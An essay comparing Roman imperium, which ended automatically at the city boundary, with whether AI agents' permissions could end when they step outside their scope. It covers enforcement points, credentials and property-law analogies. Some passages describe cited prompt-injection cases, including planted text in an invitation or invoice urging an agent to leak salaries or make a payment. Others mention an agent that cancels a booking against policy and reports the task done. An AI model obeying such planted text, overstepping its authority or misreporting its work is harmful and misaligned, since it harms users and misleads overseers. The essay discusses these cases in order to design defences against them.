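# Authority that ends automatically at a boundary: Roman imperium and the permissions of AI agents

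## The question: can an agent's permissions end at a line?

Senior Roman magistrates and provincial governors held *imperium*, the power of command. On the common account, a governor lost it automatically if he led his troops across the boundary into Italy, without a vote or dismissal from Rome. The famous case is Julius Caesar, who crossed the Rubicon, a small river between his province and Italy, in January 49 BC. Popular versions differ on whether anyone else had to act. According to National Geographic's *How Julius Caesar Started a Big War by Crossing a Small Stream* (2017), a governor who brought troops into Italy "would be declared a public enemy", which implies that someone had to make the declaration. The next section tests the common account against the Roman evidence.

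A similar question now arises in software. An AI agent pursues a goal by calling tools, such as file access, email or payment services, under permissions that a person or an organisation has given it. If the agent goes outside those permissions, could that act end them immediately, without an administrator deciding to withdraw them? Forfeiture here means that the holder loses authority by crossing a boundary, without any further decision. It goes further than blocking the one bad request, which leaves every other permission in place.

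A permission that ends automatically at a line is attractive because nobody has to be watching. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions from one task to the next, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority at all.

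### An agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose a company's finance manager gives an agent the job of reconciling November's supplier invoices, which means matching each invoice against the ledger and paying what the company owes. The agent may read only the invoice folder, write to only one ledger, and pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to 5,000 euros in total. These permissions all end at 18:00.

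By 15:20 the agent has paid out 3,100 euros, and another payment of 900 euros is queued. It then finds a ledger entry that matches no invoice. The payee looks like a person rather than a firm, so perhaps somebody booked a salary advance to the wrong account. To check, the agent tries to open the payroll folder.

A conscientious bookkeeper might well do the same. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a class of failures like this one, which occur in normal use with no attacker or malicious instruction. The agent follows instructions and has tools with real effects, but the model lacks the facts that make an action forbidden.

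The same attempt could also result from an attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address, and the assistant proposes a call to the personnel system. In the paper's design, a check refuses the call because the personnel system lies outside the task and because the request came from an untrusted document, so the sentence does not have to be recognised as an attack. A boundary has the same advantage in the invoice case, since a check on which folder the agent is opening works whatever the reason for opening it. However, the boundary alone cannot show whether the agent is acting on the bookkeeper's hunch or the thief's instruction.

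### One tool call, from request to result

A language model cannot open a folder. It produces text, and other software acts on some of that text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, states that the model never runs anything itself. For example, one call that the invoice agent is allowed to make is to read a single invoice.

1. The company's application sends the model the task, along with a list of tools and the form that each tool's inputs must take.
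2. The model produces a structured request. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, it contains an identifier, the name of a tool and an input. Here the tool reads files and the input is the location of one invoice.
3. An enforcement point, which is a component outside the model that checks an action before it takes effect, compares the request with the agent's limits. Is the file in the invoice folder? Is it before 18:00?
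4. If the request passes, the application forwards it to the file service with a credential attached. A credential is the data, such as a token or key, that a service accepts as proof of permission.
5. The service checks the credential, reads the file and returns the contents. The application adds them to the conversation, the model produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools.

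The fourth and fifth steps have a widely used specification. The Model Context Protocol is an open set of rules for connecting models to tools and data, and its *Authorization* (2026) requires a token with every web request, even within one session. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. These rules are optional for people who build on the protocol. Where they apply, the repeated checks matter for forfeiture, because a service that checked a credential only in the morning would not detect that the agent had lost it by the afternoon.

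The third step is the one a builder can leave out without anything seeming to break. Surapani and colleagues say that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and the surrounding system still has to decide whether to allow it. Written instructions and training can make bad proposals rarer, but they cannot guarantee that a particular one will fail.

It is hard to decide where to put the check. A check next to the model has access to the task and the proposed inputs, but calls that reach the service by another route bypass it. A check at the file service covers every route, but it may receive only a valid token and a folder name, without the information that the task was to reconcile invoices. Some tools leave fewer options. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives them. The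 customer can decide whether to switch such a tool on, but a check in the customer's application comes too late to stop a particular search.

### What the manager gave the agent

Delegated authority is a right to act that one party gives another, within limits the giver sets. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a grant in which the user passes on part of her own authority under stated conditions, and the organisation's policy caps what she can pass on. The finance manager cannot let the agent read files she has no right to read herself. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats the relation as a kind of contract between a human and an agent. Unlike an ordinary contract, it is evaluated continuously by software while the agent works.

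The agent's scope is the set of actions, resources and conditions that somebody has authorised for it. In the example, the actions are reading, writing and paying; the resources are a folder, a ledger and a list of suppliers; and the conditions are the 5,000 euros and the 18:00 deadline. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In OAuth, a common framework for giving one program limited access to another service, a scope can be a short label meaning little more than "may read files". Such a label cannot specify a purpose, a recipient or a particular set of documents.

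*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), a later addition to OAuth, comes closer to what the manager had in mind. It defines a way to write detailed limits as structured data, so that a program can request permission to transfer 45 euros to a named merchant, or to read one directory and write to one file. Most of the invoice agent's scope would fit this format, but the manager would need separate entries for reading the invoice folder and writing to the ledger. An entry that lists several actions and several locations covers every combination of them, so a single entry would also let the agent write to the invoice folder, which she never intended. The spending limit is harder to express because an amount attached to one payment limits only that payment. To enforce "5,000 euros in total", some component has to keep a running total.

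The credential that the file service accepts can allow more than the scope the manager authorised. If the company's system issues a single key for the whole finance drive, the key also opens the payroll folder, whatever scope she wrote down. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem in another invoice case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, without telling it that the job was read-only. The payment service makes the payment because the credential is valid and correctly identifies the caller, but the service cannot check whether anyone authorised the call, and nobody did.

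### Authority and power

More generally, this is a gap between an actor's authority, which is what it is permitted to do, and its power, which is what it is able to do. With a key to the whole drive, the invoice agent has the power to read payroll records but not the authority to do so.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of some 177,000 publicly available agent tools, takes an agent's tools to define the range of actions open to it. A tool that clicks a mouse anywhere on a screen adds far more to that range than one that looks up exchange rates. Adding a tool can therefore easily increase an agent's power without anybody having thought about its authority. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions its authorisation allows.

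*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that cancels a reservation against company policy. The agent has no authority to cancel but still has the power to, because the limit exists only in its written instructions and the booking tool accepts any correctly formed call. The cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report the task as complete.

Organisations can often tolerate this kind of gap with people. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that many employees could misuse their access but mostly don't, because of professional norms, supervision and the risk of being fired or taken to court. Agents do not have those restraints. An official who hears that his authority has ended has reasons to stop even if nobody takes away his keys, but it is unsafe to assume that an agent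 does. Rome had a similar problem. If the common account is right, Caesar lost the right to command at the Rubicon but still had a legion with him.

This report uses "authority" differently from the security literature on object capabilities, a design in which a program can use only the objects it holds a reference to. That literature reserves "permission" for direct access to an object and uses "authority" to cover effects that a program can bring about indirectly, as *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) explains. Authority in that sense is closer to what this report calls power.

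### What an automatic loss requires

A rule that says "the agent loses its permissions if it leaves its scope" changes only the agent's authority. For the loss to happen in practice, there must also be a line, a way to detect when the agent crosses it, a way to enforce the loss, and a rule for what happens next.

Software has to be able to test the line. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as an example of an instruction that states a goal and leaves the model to infer the permitted operations, objects and recipients. "Read only this folder" is much better, because a folder has a location and a program can compare two locations. But the line that is easy to test may not be the one the manager cared about. If she had said "do whatever the reconciliation needs", looking at the payroll records might have been within bounds, whereas the folder rule forbids it.

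Detecting a crossing requires an enforcement point on the route that the call actually takes. It also requires a definition of a crossing. A man on the far bank of a river has crossed it, but if the check works, the invoice agent never receives a payroll record. One could say that the agent has crossed nothing, or that the attempt is enough. Either rule is workable, but somebody has to choose one beforehand. Otherwise the loss of permissions will have to wait for a person's judgement.

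To be effective, forfeiture must also remove the permissions that the agent was using properly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should answer an out-of-scope call with an error, and the agent keeps its existing permissions. Forfeiture would also end the agent's access to the invoice folder, the ledger and the payment service, each of which may hold or accept a different credential. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside a user's online accounts, argues that withdrawing an agent's authority should invalidate its active credentials and stop pending automated actions.

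Actions still pending when an agent's authority changes are easy to forget. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue while its trading limit shrinks. Each authorisation carries a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. An enforcement point just before the broker compares the order's version number with the current one and rejects the order as out of date. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker in a single trading setting, so the tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it would work across a company's payment systems.

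The agent was allowed to queue the 900-euro payment when it did. If the bank sends the money a few seconds after the payroll attempt, the company needs a rule for whether the payment stands. It also needs a rule for who may restore the agent's permissions and on what terms. The simplest rule to write would cancel everything that takes effect after 15:20, but it would leave the supplier unpaid because of a folder that had nothing to do with the payment.

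## What Roman commanders lost, and where they lost it

A Roman governor's imperium ended at the *pomerium*, the religious and legal boundary of the city of Rome, and not at the Rubicon, some 200 miles further north, where the common account places the loss. A governor who crossed the Rubicon with his army broke different rules by leaving the province that the state had assigned to him and bringing an army into Italy. By Caesar's day it was a crime to leave a province without permission, and an army in Italy could mean civil war, but there is no good evidence that either act ended a governor's imperium.

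### The city boundary

Rome elected its consuls and praetors for one year, which was too short for many of its wars. From 327 BC it allowed some of them to carry on afterwards "in place of" a consul or praetor. Historians call these men promagistrates (proconsuls or propraetors). A promagistrate no longer held an elected office. He had a task and the imperium to carry it out, but he could use that imperium only outside Rome. A proconsul's authority ended when he crossed the pomerium, as Sawiński (2010) explains in *Some Comments on the Character and Scope of the Power of Proconsuls*.

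The clearest contemporary evidence is a letter Cicero wrote in 54 BC to Lentulus Spinther, the governor of Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey. Appius Claudius, one of that year's consuls, wanted to take over the province but had not secured the *lex curiata*, a traditional vote that confirmed a magistrate's powers. He argued that he didn't need it because the senate had already given him a province, and a law of the dictator Sulla therefore let him hold imperium until he entered the city. Appius was arguing in his own interest, and Cicero reports that opinions differed on whether Lentulus had to make way for a successor who lacked the vote. Despite this disagreement about how imperium began, nobody in the letter questions that it ended when the commander entered the city.

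Appius also tied the end of imperium to an event rather than a date. A governor could hand over his province, travel home and wait for months or even years with his imperium intact, as long as he stayed out of Rome. The senate could meet such men in the temples of Bellona and Apollo, just outside the city boundary. When Pompey was proconsul, he stayed outside the city to keep his command, and the senators went out to hear him. A proconsul could not summon the senators himself, so a praetor in Rome had to do it for him.

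Caesar once gave up a command by crossing the city boundary. In 60 BC he returned from governing Further Spain, hoping for a triumph, the victory procession through the city, which required him to keep his imperium until then. He also wanted to stand for consul, and candidates had to declare themselves in person inside Rome. According to Plutarch's life of Caesar, he asked the senate to let him stand in his absence, but his opponent Cato blocked this by talking until the day ended. Caesar then entered the city, which ended his imperium without anyone having to dismiss him. He lost his chance at a triumph but was elected consul.

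The change was visible at the city gate. A man with imperium had lictors, attendants who walked in front of him carrying bundles of rods called *fasces*. Cicero's speech *In Pisonem* (1931 translation) mocks Piso, a former governor of Macedonia, for creeping home with no one to greet him. At the gate, his lictors threw off their military cloaks and put on togas that somebody had ready for them.

Historians cannot say exactly where the line ran in this period. Froehlich (2022), in a review of Emmelius's *Das Pomerium*, notes that the ancient sources fundamentally contradict one another. Koortbojian, in *Crossing the pomerium* (2020), treats the boundary as more a concept than a physical line, and doubts the usual view that Rome kept all troops out of the city. The uncertainty hardly affects the cases here, because Pompey stayed well away from the line and Piso entered the city through a gate.

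A more awkward case is Verres, who governed Sicily in the late 70s BC. He had set out from Rome in his general's cloak, after making the customary vows, but Cicero alleged that he was then repeatedly carried back into the city at night to visit a woman. Marugame (丸亀, 2017), in *ローマ帝政成立前後の「インペリウム」*, a study of what Roman writers meant by imperium, takes Cicero to imply that Verres's imperium had lapsed. If so, it made no difference in Sicily, where Verres went on giving orders and judgments for three years. Cicero was prosecuting Verres and had every reason to make the night visits sound bad. Even so, the story shows that an automatic loss of imperium could have little effect if nobody in a position to enforce it did so.

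### What a consul kept inside the city

A consul who crossed the pomerium was still a consul, but historians disagree about what power he had left. Theodor Mommsen, whose nineteenth-century account of Roman public law was long the standard one, held that imperium took two forms. Citizens could appeal against *imperium domi* ("at home"), which applied inside the city, but soldiers could not appeal against *imperium militiae* ("on campaign"), which applied outside it. In Mommsen's scheme, as Marugame sets it out, a governor had power only outside the pomerium and city magistrates had power up to a mile beyond it, so both could act within that mile.

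Fred Drogula, a historian of Roman command, rejects this. In his view, imperium was only military command, and it normally existed only outside the pomerium. Inside, magistrates used *potestas*, the ordinary power of their office. Imperium entered the city only in special cases, such as a triumph, a dictatorship or an emergency decree of the senate. A 2016 review of Drogula's *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire* finds his thesis plausible, while Sawiński calls it strongly controversial.

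The way Romans used the word *imperium* seems to count against Drogula. The emperor Augustus wrote that he had carried out two censuses with consular imperium, and counting citizens requires no troops. Marugame stresses this, along with Cicero's remark that Rome created the tribunes of the plebs, who worked inside the city, to counter the consuls' imperium. Mommsen's clean line between "home" and "campaign" also fails. The assembly that elected the consuls had to meet outside the pomerium because it counted as an army, yet there is no sign that the voters took a soldier's oath or that the presiding consul wore a general's cloak. Marugame concludes that the Romans drew no sharp boundary between the two, in space or in function.

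The dispute matters much less for a promagistrate. A consul kept some authority inside the pomerium on both accounts. Mommsen argues that his imperium changed form at the boundary, and Drogula that he fell back on the potestas of his office. A promagistrate had no office, so on both accounts he became a private citizen once he was inside. His is the real case of forfeiture, because he lost all his powers at once, including those he had never misused.

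### Permission to enter

A commander celebrating a triumph had to hold imperium while he rode through Rome, the one place where a promagistrate could not hold it. The Romans therefore voted him an exemption for the day.

Livy's *The History of Rome*, written under Augustus, describes how this worked for Marcus Marcellus, who came home in 211 BC after his victories in Sicily. The senate hesitated to grant him a triumph because it had ordered him to hand his army to a successor, which suggested that the war was not over, and because his soldiers were not there to testify to what he had done. It settled on an ovation, a lesser procession, and had the tribunes ask the people to vote to let Marcellus keep his command on the day he entered the city.

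The people could refuse a commander a triumph, and in 167 BC, according to book 45 of the same history, they nearly did. Aemilius Paullus had conquered Macedonia, but his soldiers resented their small share of the plunder and crowded into the assembly to vote against him. The first voting districts rejected the motion, and it passed only after an elderly ex-consul lectured the crowd. In 54 BC Gaius Pomptinus was seeking a triumph for a war he had fought in Gaul several years before. Two praetors and a tribune opposed him on the ground that no law had ever given him imperium, though Cicero thought one had been passed, in a stupid way.

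The senate also made an emergency exception in 211 BC, when Hannibal threatened Rome. It let the consuls and one proconsul, whom it had called in to defend the city, exercise military command inside the pomerium.

These votes are some of the best evidence for the rule, since Marcellus would not have needed a vote giving him imperium for a day if he could have kept his own when he entered the city. Each vote was limited to a named man and a particular occasion, and the triumphal votes lapsed at the end of the day.

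According to the historian Cassius Dio, Augustus received a proconsul's power in 23 BC that he did not have to lay down when he entered the pomerium and never had to renew. Dio adds that it outranked the governors' power in the provinces. Other proconsuls still lost their imperium when they crossed the pomerium into the city, but by then Augustus commanded most of the legions.

### Leaving the province

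A governor's other boundary was his *provincia*. The word first meant a task, usually a war, and only gradually came to mean a territory. *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors* (Drogula, 2011) argues that only this change made it possible to confine commanders.

In 207 BC the consul Gaius Claudius Nero was assigned to fight Hannibal in southern Italy. When he learned that Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal had arrived in the north with a second army, in the area assigned to his fellow consul, Nero secretly hurried north on his own initiative. The two consuls destroyed Hasdrubal's army together. Drogula explains that a consul understood his province as a war against a particular enemy, so he could do anything that helped to destroy that enemy.

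A Roman commander's authority probably did not always end automatically at the boundary of his province. In book 27 of Livy, the consul Nero decides that it is no time for each commander to fight inside the limits of his own province, which implies that he thought such limits existed and that he was crossing them. When the consuls celebrated their victory, his colleague rode in the chariot and Nero followed on a horse, partly because the battle had taken place in the colleague's province. So the limits affected how Nero was honoured, but he kept his command throughout.

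It is hard to draw a boundary around a war because the enemy moves. To decide whether Nero had left his province, somebody would have had to decide whether fighting Hasdrubal was part of the war against Hannibal, and a victory would have influenced the answer. A consul could also finish a war and go home early, but commanding in a territory such as Sicily had no similar end point. When a praetor claimed in 180 BC that he had completed his province of Nearer Spain by winning a battle, the senate replied that the place still needed a commander.

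Territories raise fewer questions of this kind. Sicily and Sardinia are islands, and the senate told its first commanders in Spain to fix the border between the two provinces there. The invoice agent's instructions could define a province in the older sense of a task, such as "reconcile November's invoices", or in the later sense of a territory, such as "read only this folder".

The case of Gaius Cassius Longinus falls somewhere between the two. As consul in 171 BC he had Gaul as his province, meaning what is now northern Italy, but he set off with his army for Macedonia, where Rome was fighting a more promising war. According to Book 43 of Livy, the outraged senate sent three envoys after him the same day to order him not to start a war with anyone without its approval.

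Historians disagree about what Cassius did wrong. Drogula argues that he abandoned the enemy the senate had given him. He points out that Cato, as consul in 195 BC, crossed from one Spanish province into the other to pursue the war he had been sent to fight, and the senate did not complain. The review of *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire* lists Cassius among several commanders who seem to have needed permission to leave their provinces, which would make little sense unless those provinces had some geographical extent. Cassius had left both his region and his enemy, so his case alone cannot settle the matter. In Livy, though, the senators object that he had crossed into another man's province, which slightly favours the reviewer. On either reading, Cassius's command did not lapse when he crossed the border, and the senate had to send somebody after him.

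#### The lex Porcia and Sulla's law

In about 100 BC the praetor Marcus Porcius Cato passed a statute requiring governors to stay in their provinces, as they were already expected to do. His *lex Porcia* survives only where other laws cite it, chiefly in a Greek inscription from Cnidos, on the coast of Turkey. It forbade a governor to knowingly and with wrongful intent draw up an army, march or travel outside his province, and required him to restrain his staff from doing so. It made exceptions for a decree of the senate, for transit, and for "reasons of state".

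The last exception looks very broad, but Drogula thinks it was risky to rely on, because a governor who had plainly left his province might have to prove in court that he had acted for the good of the state. The law that cites the lex Porcia added a fine of 200,000 sesterces and made present and future magistrates swear to observe its terms. None of its surviving clauses ends an offender's command.

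Historians disagree about the date of the lex Porcia, the law against leaving one's province. Ferrary puts it in about 121 BC, because a Marcus Porcius Cato is known to have been praetor around then. Drogula prefers 101 or 100 BC, partly because two praetors had just campaigned outside their provinces. Marcus Antonius, who in Drogula's view was governing Asia, had chased pirates into Cilicia, and Titus Didius had gone beyond Macedonia to conquer new land in Thrace. Rome kept the territory and gave both men triumphs, and both soon became consuls. Drogula thinks the senate feared that other praetors might copy them. The argument is circumstantial, but it would explain why the law came just after their successes.

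Sulla then made the offence treason. In his speech against Piso, Cicero lists what Sulla's treason law and other statutes plainly forbade: leaving a province, leading an army out of it, waging war on one's own initiative, and entering a foreign kingdom without orders from the people or the senate. He was thinking of Aulus Gabinius, the governor of Syria, who had just taken his army to Egypt and restored its exiled king.

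Gabinius's case is a very clean test of Sulla's law. He did everything on Cicero's list, then returned to Syria and governed until his successor arrived. He stood trial for treason only after he came home in 54 BC, and the jury acquitted him by 38 votes to 32. Cicero blamed incompetent prosecutors, bad jurors and pressure from Pompey. If leaving Syria with an army had ended Gabinius's imperium, he would have spent his last months there as a private citizen in charge of legions, and Cicero, who loathed him, would surely have attacked him for it.

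An older case supports this. In 204 BC Scipio, who was preparing to invade Africa from Sicily, faced several charges, including that he had left his province without authority. A commander was immune from prosecution while he held his command, so, as Bauman shows in *The Abrogation of Imperium*, Scipio's opponents wanted the tribunes to propose a bill to strip him of his imperium. A senator named Metellus objected that this would amount to condemning Scipio without a trial, and the senate sent a commission of inquiry instead. Both sides assumed that Scipio still had his imperium.

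### Italy and the Rubicon

By the first century BC a governor was not supposed to bring his army into Italy without authorisation. The laws just described already covered this, since he would have to leave his province to do it. Cicero's return from Cilicia is good evidence that a governor kept his imperium when he entered Italy, contrary to the common account that he lost it at the border.

Cicero evidently thought that he had imperium in Italy, and both sides in the civil war between Caesar and Pompey treated him as though he did. He landed at Brundisium, in the heel of Italy, in November 50 BC. His troops had hailed him as a victorious general after fighting in the mountains, and he hoped for a triumph, so his lictors carried their fasces wreathed in laurel. He reached the outskirts of Rome in early January and stayed there. When the war broke out he left before dawn, and he told his friend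 Atticus that he did so to avoid being seen, especially with his laurelled lictors. Pompey's side then gave him charge of the coast of Campania. He still had the lictors when he returned to Brundisium after Pompey's defeat in 48 BC, and in a later speech he thanked Caesar for letting him keep the fasces as long as he saw fit.

He had no army with him, so his case does not prove that a governor could bring troops and keep his imperium. But others had done so. In 71 BC, after Sulla's legislation, Pompey brought his army back from Spain and kept it near Rome until his triumph at the end of the year. He can hardly have lost his imperium at the Alps.

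Mommsen's view somewhat resembles the common account. He believed that Sulla had confined the consuls and praetors to duties in the city during their year of office, and that the zone of "home" had therefore extended to all of Italy. The historian Adalberto Giovannini found no evidence for any such law and, as Marugame reports, called it Mommsen's invention. Even if Mommsen was right, a wider "home" zone would not explain Cicero's lictors.

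The evidence supports a narrower claim. A governor who took his army out of his province without permission committed a crime, and if he brought it into Italy he also threatened Rome. His imperium ended when he entered the city, or when the people or the senate took it from him. National Geographic's statement that such a governor would be declared a public enemy is closer to the evidence than the story that he lost his imperium automatically.

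Caesar's opponents relied on decisions of the senate, rather than on the Rubicon, to end his command. On 1 January 49 BC the senate voted that he must dismiss his army by a fixed date or be treated as acting against the state, but two tribunes vetoed the motion. On 7 January it passed its emergency decree, and within days it had named successors for his provinces. Caesar's own history of the war never mentions the Rubicon. When he reached Rome that spring, according to Cassius Dio, the senate met him outside the pomerium. Although he had just overrun Italy, he seems still to have observed, at least for that meeting, the boundary where his command really would have ended.

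### Soldiers who went on obeying

Sulla had shown in 88 BC how much the city boundary depended on the army. He was consul, and the senate had given him command of the war against Mithridates, king of Pontus. While he was with his troops in Campania, a tribune won a vote to transfer the command to Sulla's rival Marius. According to the historian Appian, the soldiers expected rich plunder from the war and were afraid that Marius would take other men. When Marius's officers arrived to take over, the troops stoned them. Sulla then marched on Rome with six legions.

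A vote of the people had taken the Mithridatic command from Sulla, and as consul he had no ordinary right to command troops inside the pomerium. When he marched on Rome, all but one of his senior officers deserted him because they would not lead an army against their own country, but the common soldiers stayed. He took the city in a day, then had his opponents outlawed and their laws annulled.

Caesar needed fewer men than Sulla. By his own account, he assembled the Thirteenth Legion in January 49 BC and told the soldiers what his enemies had done to him, and they shouted that they were ready to defend their general. He was not a neutral reporter, but they did follow him into Italy. His best officer, Labienus, went over to Pompey. As with Sulla, the people who took the legal position seriously were mostly of high rank, and there were too few of them to stop an army. Many of the soldiers had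 served under Caesar for years, and even after a decree in Rome they still looked to him for their pay, their plunder and eventually their land.

The pomerium worked in ordinary times for much the same reason. A commander who came home for a triumph had usually left his army behind or was about to dismiss it. He now needed a praetor to call the senate, the senate to approve his triumph, and the people to vote him imperium for the day. If he entered the city early, they could stop treating him as a commander without having to arrest him or argue with him, and by then he had few people left to command.

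This could also work in the field if the people there accepted it. In 177 BC the consul Gaius Claudius feared that two proconsuls, Junius and Manlius, would finish a war in Histria, at the head of the Adriatic, before he could take the credit. He rushed out of Rome by night, without making his vows on the Capitol and without the lictors in military cloaks who should have gone with him. Livy says that the proconsuls told him they would obey his orders once he had left the city in the proper way. Claudius told Manlius's deputy to put both men in chains, but the deputy refused, and the soldiers would not obey Claudius either.

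Drogula infers that a consul had no imperium until he had performed the rites. Marugame thinks that he already had it but that it did not yet work as a military command. The distinction made no difference in the camp, where Claudius was consul but no one would carry out his orders. He went back to Rome, made his vows, set out again with his lictors correctly dressed, and took over the war.

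## Forfeiture compared with refusal, expiry, revocation and punishment

A loss of authority counts as forfeiture if it meets three conditions:

1. The holder's own act triggers the loss.
2. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether the authority should end.
3. The holder loses authority that would have covered other, permitted acts.

A proconsul who entered Rome met all of these conditions. The invoice agent would meet them if trying to open the payroll folder also ended its right to read invoices and pay suppliers, without any action by an administrator.

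The act that triggers forfeiture need not be wrong. Caesar broke no rule when he entered the city in 60 BC to stand for consul. The definition depends only on what triggered the loss and how far it went, although "forfeiture" suggests a penalty in ordinary English.

| | Does the holder's own act trigger it? | Does it work without a later decision? | Does it remove authority for other, permitted acts? |
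|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Suspension | Not necessarily | Usually not | Only for a time |
| Punishment | Yes | No | Sometimes |

If the file service refuses the payroll request, the agent gets an error and goes back to its invoices. At 18:00 its permissions expire however well it has behaved. The finance manager might revoke them earlier because of the payroll attempt, or because she wants to do the reconciliation herself, but either way she has to decide to do so. Punishment requires someone to find the holder at fault and choose a penalty, which may not affect the holder's authority. The Roman fine for leaving a province, for example, did not end a governor's command.

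Suspension is harder to separate from forfeiture because software can suspend a permission automatically. *Overlaying Governance* gives the example of an employee who lets an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network. The system tests that condition at each request, so the agent loses the permission when it leaves the network and regains it when it returns. Forfeited authority does not come back by itself. Cicero's complaint about Verres's night visits to Rome would have had no legal point if a governor recovered his imperium by walking out of the city.

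### Land that returns to its former owner

Property law has long distinguished a right that ends by itself from one that ends only when somebody acts. In 1941 W. E. and Jennie Hutton gave an Illinois school district about an acre and a half of farmland. The land was "to be used for school purpose only" and would otherwise revert to the Huttons. The district held classes there until 1973 and then used the building for storage. The Huttons' heir did nothing to reclaim the land, but in 1977 he transferred his interest in it to the Mahrenholzes, who owned the surrounding farmland.

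In *Mahrenholz v. County Board of School Trustees* (1981), the Illinois Appellate Court had to decide which kind of estate the deed had created, because that determined whether the heir had anything to transfer. Under a *fee simple determinable*, the land goes back to the grantor or his heirs as soon as the holder breaks the limit. Under a *fee simple subject to a condition subsequent*, a breach only gives them a right to retake the land, and the holder still owns it until they do. Illinois law did not let the heir transfer an unused right to retake land, but he could transfer the land itself if it had become his automatically in 1973.

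The court decided that the deed had created the self-ending estate. It relied mainly on the word "only", which suggested that the Huttons had given the land only for as long as the school needed it. Phrases such as "so long as" and "until" usually have this effect, whereas "provided that" and "on condition that" usually mean that the grantor must act to reclaim the land. The school board cited Illinois decisions favoring the second reading when a deed is ambiguous, so a few different words in the deed could easily have changed the outcome.

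The court associates "forfeiture" with the estate that the grantor must act to end, because a grantor would choose that form to compel the holder to obey. This usage can mislead here, since forfeiture as defined above is closer to the estate that ends automatically.

The court also quotes William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, whose examples of self-ending grants include land granted to a man for as long as he is parson of Dale and land granted until he has made £500 from it. The second grant resembles the invoice agent's spending limit. The agent's own payments end its authority once they total 5,000 euros, without anyone deciding to end it. The agent has used up its authority but not forfeited it, because it was never authorised to pay more.

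After the court classified the Huttons' deed, it was still unclear whether the land had reverted, because the court had not decided whether storage was a "school purpose". The trial took place twelve years after the Mahrenholzes first sued. The judge visited the building, heard conflicting evidence about unused desks and money spent on the roof, and found that the district was still using the building for school purposes. An appeal court upheld the finding, so the land had never reverted.

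California no longer allows such estates. Its *Civil Code section 885.020*, as Public.Law prints it, converts every fee simple determinable into an estate that lasts until the former owner exercises a power to end it. The former owner no longer gets the land back automatically, but nobody should discover years later that ownership changed without any visible event.

### Offices that fall vacant

Some public offices also end automatically. Section 30 of New York's Public Officers Law (*Creation of vacancies*) lists events on which an office "shall be vacant". One is that a local officer no longer lives in the district where he is required to live. The list separately includes a court judgment that the office is forfeited or vacant, which implies that moving away is enough without a judgment.

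The same section has a weaker rule for people whom the governor appoints to boards and commissions. If a member misses three consecutive regular meetings without an accepted excuse, the office "may be deemed vacant" so that a successor can be nominated. Somebody has to choose to treat the office as vacant, whereas the residence rule leaves no such choice. The legislature has, however, added many exceptions to the residence rule, including ones for police officers and firefighters who live in nearby counties and for the city court judge of Hudson.

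An office can fall vacant without anyone noticing. Frank Weaver, the elected clerk of Glenville, moved to another county with his family on 8 November 1901 to run a hotel. For almost eight weeks he kept the clerk's office open and drew the pay as before, and even the town supervisor did not know he had moved. In December he signed the public notice for a vote on creating a new village. The vote passed, and its opponents argued that the notice was void because Weaver was no longer clerk. In *In re the Appeal by Collins & Maynard*, the court agreed that he had lost the office when he moved, but upheld the notice because the whole town had taken him for the clerk.

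Section 37 of the same New York law, in the text that FindLaw publishes, requires the county clerk to notify the governor immediately of the vacancy created when an officer stops living in the required district. The clerk can do this only after finding out that the officer has moved.

Finding out whether an official lives in a district can involve more than checking where he sleeps. In 1990 James Curry bought a house in Warren County, New York, and moved in with his wife and daughter. Two years later the voters of neighbouring Hamilton County elected him district attorney, a post that required him to live there. In *Matter of Hosley v. Curry*, Judge Levine (1995), writing for the state's highest court, took "inhabitant" to mean someone with a legal domicile in the district. A person changes domicile only by both moving and intending to make the new place a permanent home. Curry still voted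 in Hamilton County, often visited his sick mother there and said that he meant to return.

A lower appeal court had declared the office vacant, but the highest court reinstated Curry on the same facts. Anyone who alleges a change of domicile must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and Levine held that the challenger had not done so. The boundary depended partly on what Curry intended, so judges had to infer whether he had crossed it.

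#### Is it still automatic if someone has to check?

New York City requires many of its employees to live in the city, and its code describes a failure to do so as "a forfeiture of employment". However, the city must give employees notice and a chance to contest the charge before dismissing them. The city suspected Francisco Felix, one of its high-pressure plant tenders, of living in Nassau County. He brought documents to a meeting in January 2002, but most dated from the previous two days and his tax return gave a Nassau County address, and the city dismissed him.

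Felix argued that he should have had the full hearing given to civil servants accused of misconduct. Judge Smith (2004) disagreed in *Matter of Felix v New York City Dept. of Citywide Admin. Servs*, reasoning that living in the city was a qualification for the job and that losing a qualification is different from doing the job badly. The New York Courts' *Matter of Sorano v City of Yonkers* applied this reasoning to section 30 and a police officer who had moved her domicile to Maryland. She too had no right to a misconduct hearing, although she lost her job only after an investigation.

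Forfeiture may require somebody to establish whether the event that triggers it happened. If it did, the holder loses authority without anyone having to decide whether the holder should.

The date authority ends also matters. Weaver lost his office on the day he moved, and the court only recognised this later. Felix kept his job until the city had examined his papers and written to him. Despite the wording of the city code, his case is closer to revocation by a city that had given up most of its discretion.

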